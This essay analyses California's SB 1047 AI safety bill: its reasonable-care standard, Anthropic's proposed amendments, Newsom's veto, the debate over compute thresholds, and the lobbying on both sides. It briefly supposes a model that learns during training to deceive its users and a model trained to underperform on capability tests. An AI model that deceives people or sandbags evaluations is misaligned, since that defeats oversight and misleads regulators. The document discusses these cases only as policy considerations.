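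Critics objected that developers could not know whether they complied. Supporters had a strong reply, because developers already faced that uncertainty. Anyone harmed by an AI model could sue its developer for negligence under section 1714, which has neither the bill's four factors nor a published protocol to point to. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* therefore claimed that the bill provided more clarity than existing law, and Brookings agreed that it largely clarified a duty that developers already had. Wiener added that the bill was narrower, because only the Attorney General could sue under it and only over extreme harms.

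This reply is right about the standard but understates how much the bill added. Wiener told Assemblymember Joe Patterson that the bill would not stop other lawsuits, so developers would have faced the new duties on top of the old ones. Existing law also does not cover everything that the bill did. Wiener conceded that the law was "probably a little unsettled" on whether a developer is liable when a stranger misuses its model. And in 2019 the California Supreme Court decided that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover purely economic losses in negligence, a rule that could leave many victims of a cyberattack without a claim. Above all, a negligence claim requires an injury, while SB 1047 would have imposed its duties before training and again before release.

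Wiener also told the committee that a company that had done the safety evaluation would be "protected". Neither the June text nor the enrolled bill gave such protection. A developer could run all its tests and still break the law by installing poor safeguards. A safe harbor that treated developers as compliant if they followed an approved standard would have answered much of the vagueness objection, but in 2024 no standard was good enough to approve.

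### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a 65-mile-an-hour speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. SB 1047 used mostly numerical rules to determine which models it covered, and mostly standards, which require judgment, to determine what their developers had to do.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules and standards differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do that work in advance for a rule, and courts do it afterwards for a standard. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they are worth writing for things that people do often and in much the same way, such as driving. By this reasoning, a standard suited covered models better, because in 2024 perhaps half a dozen companies expected to train one soon, each model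 would differ from the last, and all of the companies could afford lawyers.

Early rules can also be wrong. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes tried to turn reasonable care at railroad crossings into a rule. He wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, because a train might arrive while the driver walked back to the car. Anthropic made the same argument about AI when it called safety plans "wet clay" and warned that detailed requirements could lock the industry into poor practices.

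But Kaplow's argument assumes that courts will eventually clarify the standard. Reasonable driving became fairly predictable because courts decided thousands of cases about car accidents. If SB 1047 had worked, there would have been no catastrophes and few lawsuits, so the meaning of reasonable care might have stayed uncertain for decades. Audit reports, official guidance and the occasional injunction would have had to take the place of case law. The lack of court decisions is a more serious problem than the wording, because the same words work well enough elsewhere.

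### Anthropic's plan to wait for the harm

Anthropic accepted much of the argument about immature practice and proposed a different way to enforce the bill. It objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning legal action by the state before any damage has occurred, and complained that the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate plan alone. The versions that the two committees analyzed in April and June had limited most remedies to cases of harm or imminent danger, so the July 3 amendments had apparently extended them to other cases. Calvin's account of August also suggests this, because it says that developers could "now" be fined only for harm or imminent danger.

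Under Anthropic's proposal, every developer of a covered model would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to produce, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the company would share liability if a court found that its plan fell short of best practices and that this contributed materially to the catastrophe.

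This approach is attractive because developers know more about their models than any agency does, and the threat of liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Anthropic thought it should appeal even to honest skeptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in but would risk liability if they were wrong.

Lawsuits deter poorly, however, when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose a company worth $2 billion could cause a $20 billion disaster, and a $30 million precaution would lower the chance of it by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $200 million on average, but it would save the company only $20 million because bankruptcy caps its loss. A company that cares only about money would therefore skip it. A much richer company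 would have better incentives, at least for disasters it could pay for. Brookings considered the August limits on enforcement the most significant amendment to the bill and thought they greatly weakened its protections.

The Legislature adopted a good deal of what Anthropic asked for:

| Anthropic's request | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Companies decide what their plans contain | Not adopted: plans still had to meet the standard of reasonable care |
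| Much less enforcement before harm | Partly adopted: fines on developers for safety violations required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions did not |
| A plan's quality counts in judging reasonable care | Adopted, and not limited to cases after a catastrophe |
| No Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| No mention of perjury | Adopted |
| No uniform pricing rules for computing and models | Adopted |
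| No requirement for precisely repeatable tests | Partly adopted: the requirement moved to before release |
| No customer checks by computing clusters | Not adopted |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | Not adopted: the limit stayed at 72 hours |

These changes won Anthropic's cautious favor, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, but the Legislature rejected the company's central idea, that the state should not judge a plan until it had failed. SB 53 came closer to that idea a year later, since developers would be "defining their own safety protocols" and then have to follow them, the chair of the Assembly privacy committee said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

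The state's remaining power to enforce SB 1047 before harm occurred depended on injunctions. The requirement that critical harm be imminent or have already occurred applied only to fines, although Brookings described it as a limit on any suit by the Attorney General. Calvin argued that the bar for an injunction was high because California courts grant one only against a threat of irreparable injury. The bar might have been lower for the state. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win its case, courts should presume that the violation threatens the public more than an injunction would hurt the defendant. An Attorney General who thought a protocol was inadequate could therefore have asked a judge to stop a release, and the judge would have had to decide, before anyone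 was hurt, what reasonable care required.

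## The veto's argument: model size or actual risk

Governor Newsom accepted much of the case for SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that the state might have to act without Congress. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, concluded that he shared the bill's safety goals but wanted a different approach.

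His objection was to how the bill chose which models to regulate. The key question, he wrote, was whether to set the threshold by cost and computing power or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". His argument was roughly this:

1. A model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger. Smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so.
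2. A law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".
3. Danger also depends on whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The bill ignored this and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.
4. Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI is developing, and should keep pace with it.

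Newsom criticized only one of the disputed definitions, that of a covered model. He did not mention reasonable care, the definition of critical harm, derivatives or open-weight models, although people had argued about all of them for months.

### Size decided who had to test

The enrolled bill used both model size and actual risk, although Newsom presented them as alternatives. Size determined which developers had to write a safety plan and test their models. Risk then determined whether they could release those models, so a company could have released a harmless model of any size.

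Researchers who favored thresholds had recommended a two-stage system of this kind. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look. US environmental regulators similarly check a contaminant's concentration before deciding whether to carry out a full risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against using a compute figure to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and SB 1047 did not use compute that way.

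Newsom had a better point about large models that turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler wanted developers to be able to drop precautions that proved unnecessary, and the EU's AI Act lets a developer show that its model poses no systemic risk even if it exceeds the threshold. The spring drafts of SB 1047 had a similar provision, the limited duty exemption, but the June rewrite removed it. After that, even a weather-forecasting model that passed every test could have needed annual audits and a shutdown capability. This is probably the best example of strict standards for a "basic function". But the Legislature could have kept the threshold and fixed this by releasing developers from some duties after testing.

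### Small models and false security

The claim about small, specialized models was reasonable. Heim and Koessler report that specialized biological tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, generally take about one-hundredth as much computing to train as general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

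A rule based on size would have missed some dangerous models, but it could still have been justified for the models it covered. Similarly, hotels need fire inspections even if the law that requires them doesn't cover small guesthouses.

Newsom tried to close this gap by arguing that the bill could create a false sense of security. That would justify a veto only if regulating large models made the public or the Legislature less cautious about small ones, and if the added danger outweighed the law's benefit. He gave no evidence for either. The same argument would count against any partial law, including the dozen or more bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

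In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz pointed out that a governor worried about small models should have wanted a broader bill. He did not believe Newsom would have signed one, and thought the real explanation for the veto was political.

A broader bill would also have been hard to write. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At the price and chip speed used earlier to estimate the cost of a covered model, that much compute would cost about $139,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Hooker (2024) noted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that one biological model had already used six times that much compute without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training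 data. Covering small models therefore means regulating many more people, most of whom are doing nothing dangerous.

### Regulating models or their uses

Newsom's third argument suggests regulating AI according to how people use it. News coverage of the veto, which Mowshowitz quotes, illustrated the idea with small models that help run electrical grids or handle medical records, and large ones that answer customer service questions.

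Rules about how a model is used work well for the electrical grid. The utility knows what the model controls and what would happen if it failed. Its engineers can test the model in that setting, and a regulator knows whom to inspect.

A customer service model is harder to regulate by use. A shop might use a general-purpose chatbot to answer questions about refunds while a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack with a pathogen. A rule about use would classify the shop as low-risk and the stranger as high-risk, but the stranger would not declare the plan, and the developer cannot know in advance which of its millions of users has one. If the developer has published the weights, it also cannot cut the stranger off. For this kind of harm, the best time to find out what the model can do is before release.

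Some dangers also arise before anyone uses a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. Its users would have little chance of detecting this and might be its victims.

SB 1047 did not regulate what models were used for. A shop that used a model to handle refunds would have had no duties under the bill, because the safety duties fell on model developers and on operators of large computing clusters. Mowshowitz slightly overstated the case in writing that a developer was "in the clear" once it could safely release a model, since the developer would still have had to undergo audits and report incidents. But those duties would not have depended on whether customers used the model for refunds or for surgery.

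Regulating use can also burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. After the veto, Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, also warned about the consequences of regulating use. California already required businesses seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

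Newsom's criteria suit problems like hiring discrimination or medical errors, where the setting is known and someone is in charge of it, but they are a poor fit for SB 1047's subject. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill covered, and that the question was whether large models would make those harms easier to cause. A state can regulate both kinds of harm, and Heim and Koessler thought that most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

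Newsom's objections also imply opposite changes to the bill. He objected that it missed dangerous small models, which is a reason to cover more models, and that it burdened basic functions, which is a reason to cover fewer. He could consistently have wanted a rule that added the dangerous small models and dropped the harmless large ones, but that would require a better way of sorting models than computing power. Without one, broadening the bill would mostly add harmless models, and narrowing it might drop dangerous ones.

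### Evidence before regulation

Newsom wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He mentioned the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure.

It was fair to ask for evidence, since nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. But much of the evidence about a new model has to come from testing it, and in 2024 no California law required companies to run such tests or keep records of the results. SB 1047 would have required both. Requiring the evidence before passing such a law would mean relying on companies to produce it voluntarily.

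*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends cost and compute thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI risks well. The paper finds little downside in process rules, such as registering a model with the government, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis of rules that stop a company from deploying a model. SB 1047 had both kinds. Its plans, tests and audits were process rules, though much more expensive than registration, while its ban on release required a judgment about the particular model.

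### The 2024 debate over compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute can serve as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it make smaller errors when predicting text, models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so they called compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They still preferred it because a developer can calculate it before training, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and a developer cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse.

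Hooker argued that a model's size was already becoming a less reliable guide to its performance. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

The gap in training compute between the two models is still large, but it is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on much more text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training data, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon.

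The comparison is also between a new model and an older one, so it shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date, which Heim and Koessler accepted. SB 1047's supporters were more concerned with where a dangerous ability would appear first. In October 2024, Transformer's reply to the veto, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most computing power. If that continued, testing the largest models would reveal new dangers early, even if small models caught up a year later.

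Hooker's criticism of forecasting is harder to answer. Researchers can predict a larger model's average error fairly well, but they often can't predict whether it will acquire a particular ability. Hooker therefore saw no scientific basis for choosing 10^26 over some other number. But Heim and Koessler concluded from the same uncertainty that regulators should look closely at models larger than any that exist, because nobody knows what those models will be able to do.

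Heim and Koessler expected any change in the link between compute and risk to be gradual, a prediction that has not held up as well. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1 percent. Reasoning models made that advice outdated within months.

### Reasoning models and distillation

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, seventeen days before the veto. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, although it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

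Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of difficult science questions and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. o1's extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the computing used to pre-train GPT-4o, so a regulator who only added up the FLOP would have judged the two models nearly identical.

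Part of the gain came from inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested as a rule of thumb that ten times more inference is worth about five times more training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times the normal inference. His rule gives a slightly lower figure, about 6 × 10^26, which is still well above SB 1047's threshold. Ord also explained that lawmakers cannot simply add inference to the total, because the threshold would no longer identify a dangerous object, and whether a model crossed it would depend on how each user ran the model.

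Later data make Ord's example look too strong. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the gains from extra inference shrink and eventually stop, and that models with more training score higher at any inference budget. To get 70 percent on the science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,000. That is a 14-fold difference, though Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives a figure equivalent to 25-fold. By spending more on inference, a smaller model can therefore match one trained with ten times the computing, but probably not one trained with a thousand times as much. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has also been falling, by a median factor of 73 a year.

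Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, also weakens training compute as a proxy for risk. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. According to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's AI safety law initially covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

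These developments support Newsom's first premise better than anything he cited. But most of the models that got around the threshold were general-purpose, not the specialized models he had in mind. Distillation also requires a capable teacher model. If the teacher is above the threshold, its developer should already have tested it for dangerous abilities that a student model might inherit.

Computing power still matters at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A threshold can therefore still identify the companies most likely to reach a new ability first, but it does much less about those that follow. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold is effective only if models below it remain safe. *Beyond Training* (2026)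 still recommends thresholds as a first screen, but not as a way of governing what happens after training.

Maldonado identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will no longer be at the frontier.

### What could replace a compute threshold

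Newsom did not specify how the state should identify "actual risks". Each of the main possible criteria also needs a definition, and most are harder to check than training compute.

| Trigger | What the law must define | When a developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Which computing counts | Before training | Misses gains from inference, tools and distillation |
| Capability tests | Which abilities, tests and scores | During or after training | Costly, and developers can influence the results |
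| Estimated risk | Which harms, and how likely is too likely | After testing, if at all | Little data to base estimates on |
| Type of use | Which uses are high-risk | When someone deploys the model | Misses hidden misuse and burdens many users |
| Number of users | Who counts as a user | After release | Too late to prevent early harm |
| Company spending | Which spending counts | Before or during the year | Misses small companies |

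Estimating risk directly comes closest to what Newsom asked for. But general-purpose AI has little history of catastrophes for calculating probabilities, so Heim and Koessler thought such estimates should inform decisions about safeguards but not yet determine them.

Capability tests are more practical. They measure what a model can do, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability, since a different prompt might bring it out. A developer might also choose weak tests or train the model to do badly on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers the law, companies have a reason not to look for one.

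If capability tests replaced the size threshold altogether, somebody would have to test every model. At $500,000, towards the low end of Chris Painter's estimate, a round of tests would add half a percent to the computing cost of a $100 million model and 50 percent to that of a $1 million model. Transformer argued that this would hurt the startups that critics of SB 1047 wanted to protect. As a compromise, it suggested covering models that pass a compute or cost threshold and any others of similar ability, but that would bring back the uncertainty of the old benchmark clause.

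Hooker proposed a moving threshold that would select the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year on an index of several measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable as the technology changed. But a developer's legal duties would depend on its competitors' models, and the developer might not know whether it was covered until that year's models had been ranked.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Officials could check most of this from company accounts, and the list of companies would change more slowly than the list of models. The law could also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or hundreds of small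 models working together.

A definition based on AI research spending would still cause disputes. A company that sells both cloud services and chatbots would have to decide which engineering and data center costs count as AI research, and lawmakers would need to stop companies from dividing the spending among subsidiaries. SB 53 later combined a compute threshold with a company revenue test.

A spending test also doesn't address Newsom's worry about small models, because it measures the size of the company instead of the size of the model. A startup that spent $5 million distilling a dangerous model would be exempt under the $1 billion test, as it would have been under SB 1047.

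## How much the definitions decided the outcome

Newsom's veto message criticized one definition, and the bill's opponents had spent months criticizing nearly all of them. These criticisms don't prove that the definitions caused the opposition or the veto. Someone who wants no state law on AI safety has a reason to complain about vague wording, because that sounds more constructive than opposing any such law.

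Between August 15 and 22, 2024, the drafters of SB 1047 removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, and added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. These amendments are a rough test of whether unclear wording was the main problem, because if it was, the people who had complained about it should have softened their opposition.

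### Before and after the amendments

Anthropic did soften its position. In July it had declined to support the bill as it stood, and blamed the broad opposition largely on provisions that were not essential to safety. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text halfway between the original and its own proposal, and judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described the letter as neither explicit support nor explicit opposition.

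Anthropic's change of position is the best evidence that the text mattered, but weaker evidence that the definitions did. Its main complaint had been about pre-harm enforcement, which the August amendments narrowed. The Legislature rejected both of Anthropic's requests about the definition of critical harm, but Anthropic changed its position anyway and named neither among its remaining concerns, which were mostly about injunctions, audits, customer checks, reporting deadlines and whistleblower rules.

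Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, changed her position much less. On August 7 Lofgren (2024) told Wiener that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, that the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model with a kill switch. Twelve days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. They credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity", welcomed the new public reporting and no longer mentioned kill switches. But they still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill", and thought the evidence was too thin, open-source development would suffer and the subject belonged to Congress.

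Their one complaint about definitions was that AI safety researchers disagreed about the scope and terms of their own field, which California's drafters could not have fixed.

OpenAI took no public position for most of the debate, then opposed the bill in mid-August. In its letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that national security risks were a federal matter and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company had not criticized a single provision. He was nearly right. OpenAI did object to letting state officials enforce safety plans for weapons risks, but not to how the bill described the plans or the risks.

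OpenAI also quoted Lofgren's letter of August 7. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the same letter in its request for a veto, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent a day later, and wrote that it shared many of her concerns. Both relied on criticism of a text that the drafters had since changed.

Other opponents barely reacted to the amendments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Meta declined to discuss them, though its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" a week earlier. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded, thought the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

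Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) had sent Wiener seven objections on August 2. The amendments addressed much of what it had written about perjury, the meaning of "reasonable assurance" and the shutdown of models outside a developer's control. The firm kept fighting the bill, and Fortune (2024) later described a "winning crusade" against it.

The Senate votes support the same conclusion. Only one senator voted against the bill in May, but nine did in late August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opposition grew while the text became clearer on most points, although the June rewrite had also made the bill stricter by removing the exemption.

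The test is crude because the amendments changed penalties and enforcement along with definitions, so nobody can tell which change shifted Anthropic's position. The amendments also came about two weeks before the session ended, after both sides had hardened their positions. Fortune (2024) reported that in July Wiener was comparing the two sides to the rival gangs in West Side Story. An organization that would have accepted the August text in March might not have wanted to reverse itself in public five months later.

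Anthropic thought something like this had happened. It told Newsom that the bill drew so much opposition partly because its supporters had underrated the need to avoid burdensome or illogical rules "until very late in the process". If so, early drafting problems could have helped create opposition that later amendments could not remove, and comparing letters from before and after August 15 would not reveal the effect.

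### Objections that wording could not meet

Open-source developers came closest to objecting to the wording itself. In their August 8 letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) raised the problem of vague definitions first. They wanted the Legislature to explain "reasonable assurance" and to broaden its definition of an open-source model, which left out many models that developers release with some legal or technical limits. The drafters dropped "reasonable assurance" a week later.

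But the three organizations also argued that a developer cannot control what people do with an open model, just as the maker of a word processor cannot stop someone from typing a ransom note. No definition would have met that objection. To meet it, the drafters would have had to give up the original developer's responsibility for modified copies, which was one of the bill's main purposes.

Other critics objected to the whole approach. Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, argued in his newsletter that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill the day after the amendments. *Pelosi Statement in Opposition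 to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) began with the work that President Biden and Congress were already doing on AI.

Andreessen Horowitz added a constitutional objection that the bill would burden interstate commerce far more than it helped Californians. The firm also complained that the text did not require a developer to have a connection with California, so companies could escape by moving away. Wiener insisted that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Confirming this in the text would have answered the second complaint but strengthened the first, since the burden on interstate commerce comes from regulating companies elsewhere.

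| Objection | Who raised it | Could new wording have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for false certificates | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Anthropic | Yes, and the drafters removed the clause |
| "Reasonable assurance" is undefined | Mozilla and its co-signers, Andreessen Horowitz | Largely, by using a familiar legal standard |
| The kill switch would reach downloaded models | Li, Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, and the drafters limited it |
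| A new agency would have vague powers | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly: the agency went, but some powers moved elsewhere |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Meta, Lofgren, Mozilla and its co-signers | Only by dropping a central duty |
| Washington should regulate this, not Sacramento | OpenAI, Lofgren, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No |
| Companies would leave or fall behind | Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | No |
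| The evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak | Lofgren | No |

Some objections also conflicted, so no threshold could have satisfied every critic. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill would cover startups. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that it would cover only a few large firms, which could then shape the rules in their own favor, and they wanted small firms to have ways to comply with the same requirements.

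Another sign is who offered alternative language. Critics whose main problem was a definition would probably have suggested a better one. In a public letter of July 1, Wiener (2024) wrote that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had first contacted Y Combinator in 2023. Anthropic sent a long list of proposed changes and got much of what it asked for. However, Wiener was not a neutral witness, and critics who think a bill is fundamentally wrong have little reason to edit it.

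Vague wording still helped these critics. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast discussion after the veto, law professor Kevin Frazier said he thought ambiguity was a big reason the bill was easy to attack, and recalled that Wiener had insisted it was not ambiguous. Dean Ball complained that he and other critics had repeated the same points for months before the sponsors changed anything central. But he thought a substantial part of the split came from different expectations about how capable and dangerous AI would become. People who expect no catastrophe will consider a duty to prevent one a waste of money, even if the duty is clearly defined.

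### Claims about jail, startups and kill switches

Supporters thought much of the opposition rested on false claims about the bill. Some were simply false, but others had been at least partly true of an earlier draft.

| Claim | Text in early July 2024 | Had it ever been true? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury required a knowing falsehood | No |
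| Developers had to guarantee that no harm was possible | "Reasonable assurance", expressly short of certainty | Nearly, in March, but only for developers who wanted an exemption |
| The bill covered small startups | A new model had to cost over $100 million | Possibly: before June 5 a cheap model could qualify if it performed well enough |
| The bill covered fine-tuning at any price | A computing threshold with no dollar floor | Literally yes, until August |
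| Developers needed a kill switch for models that others had downloaded | Unclear for the original model | Partly: spring drafts seemed to reach copies on large commercial clusters |

The claim about jail spread through a letter that Y Combinator circulated and more than 130 startup founders signed. Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. Andreessen Horowitz then made a more careful argument, that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about the size and likelihood of various harms. The firm predicted that executives' lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. This criticism was reasonable, but it does not support Y Combinator's claim about jail.

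Y Combinator also warned that the term "frontier model" might cover Google's search algorithm. Wiener pointed out that the bill did not use that term to decide which models it covered. (SB 53 does.)

Brookings said that potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill was the claim that it applied to small businesses. Andreessen Horowitz defended that claim by pointing to startups that had raised well over $100 million. But a company can raise that much without spending it all on computing for one model.

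Brookings also faulted the firm for writing that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The firm had a point, because when it wrote, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning became a developer, whatever the cost. The $10 million floor came two weeks later. At the chip speed and price used earlier, that much computing would have cost about $42 million, so few startups were at risk in 2024, but the cost would have fallen every year. The firm was wrong to add that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because people who made smaller modifications had no duties.

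Li wrote in Fortune that the kill switch would devastate the open-source community. Brookings hesitated to call this a misrepresentation, because the text at the time mentioned the developer's control only for derivatives. On August 11, Wiener (2024) assured Lofgren that the bill was clear on this point. Within two weeks, the drafters amended the passage to clarify it.

Wiener made at least one overstatement of his own. He told the investors in July that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to test or reduce the risk, but the June text also allowed the state to act when the danger was imminent.

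Clearer drafting would not have prevented every misreading. Although the definition of "reasonable assurance" already specified that certainty was not required, NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, wrote in August that developers would have to certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards". If Brookings was right that this misreading helped to get the standard removed, arguments over definitions, including mistaken ones, had a fairly direct effect on the final bill's contents. The effect of these arguments on Newsom is much harder to trace.

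### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The simplest explanation for the veto is the one Newsom gave, that the bill selected models by size instead of by risk. It fits his warning in May that California could put itself in "a perilous position" by over-regulating AI or chasing "a shiny object". But Newsom had months to ask for a different definition of a covered model if that was the real obstacle. Senator Scott Wiener wrote in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed such criticism while there was still time to make changes. Newsom's silence is weak evidence against his explanation, though, since his office said in August that it typically did not comment on pending legislation.

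The bill's sponsors blamed lobbying for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called it evidence of the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry. The campaign against the bill was large. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives (Transformer, *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill (Lovely 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).

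Lovely also reported that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, which Li did not mention in her Fortune article. After the veto, Newsom chose Li to lead a group that would propose new safeguards. His choice shows that he trusted a prominent opponent of the bill, but not that the investment influenced either of them. Li was one of the best-known AI scientists in the state, which could also explain the choice.

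Supporters lobbied too. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, and Elon Musk endorsed it. A few weeks before the veto, Newsom said the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. If he meant it, he was still undecided in September, and private persuasion mattered a good deal. The public letters don't show who spoke to him last or what that person said.

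Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the pressure from members of Congress a rare move. Eight House Democrats from California asked for a veto on August 15, and Pelosi joined them the next day. Their opposition made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that most Democrats in the Legislature had supported. But Newsom did not adopt their main argument, that AI safety was a federal matter, and wrote that California might have to act without Congress. Lofgren repeated the argument when she praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

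Alan Rozenshtein, the host of the podcast, mentioned Newsom's national prospects as a possible motive but admitted that he had "no idea". Ambition doesn't explain much about the decision, because it could have pushed Newsom either way. A veto would please technology investors and party leaders such as Pelosi, while signing would please voters, nearly 80 percent of whom supported the bill in a national YouGov poll that Brice cites.

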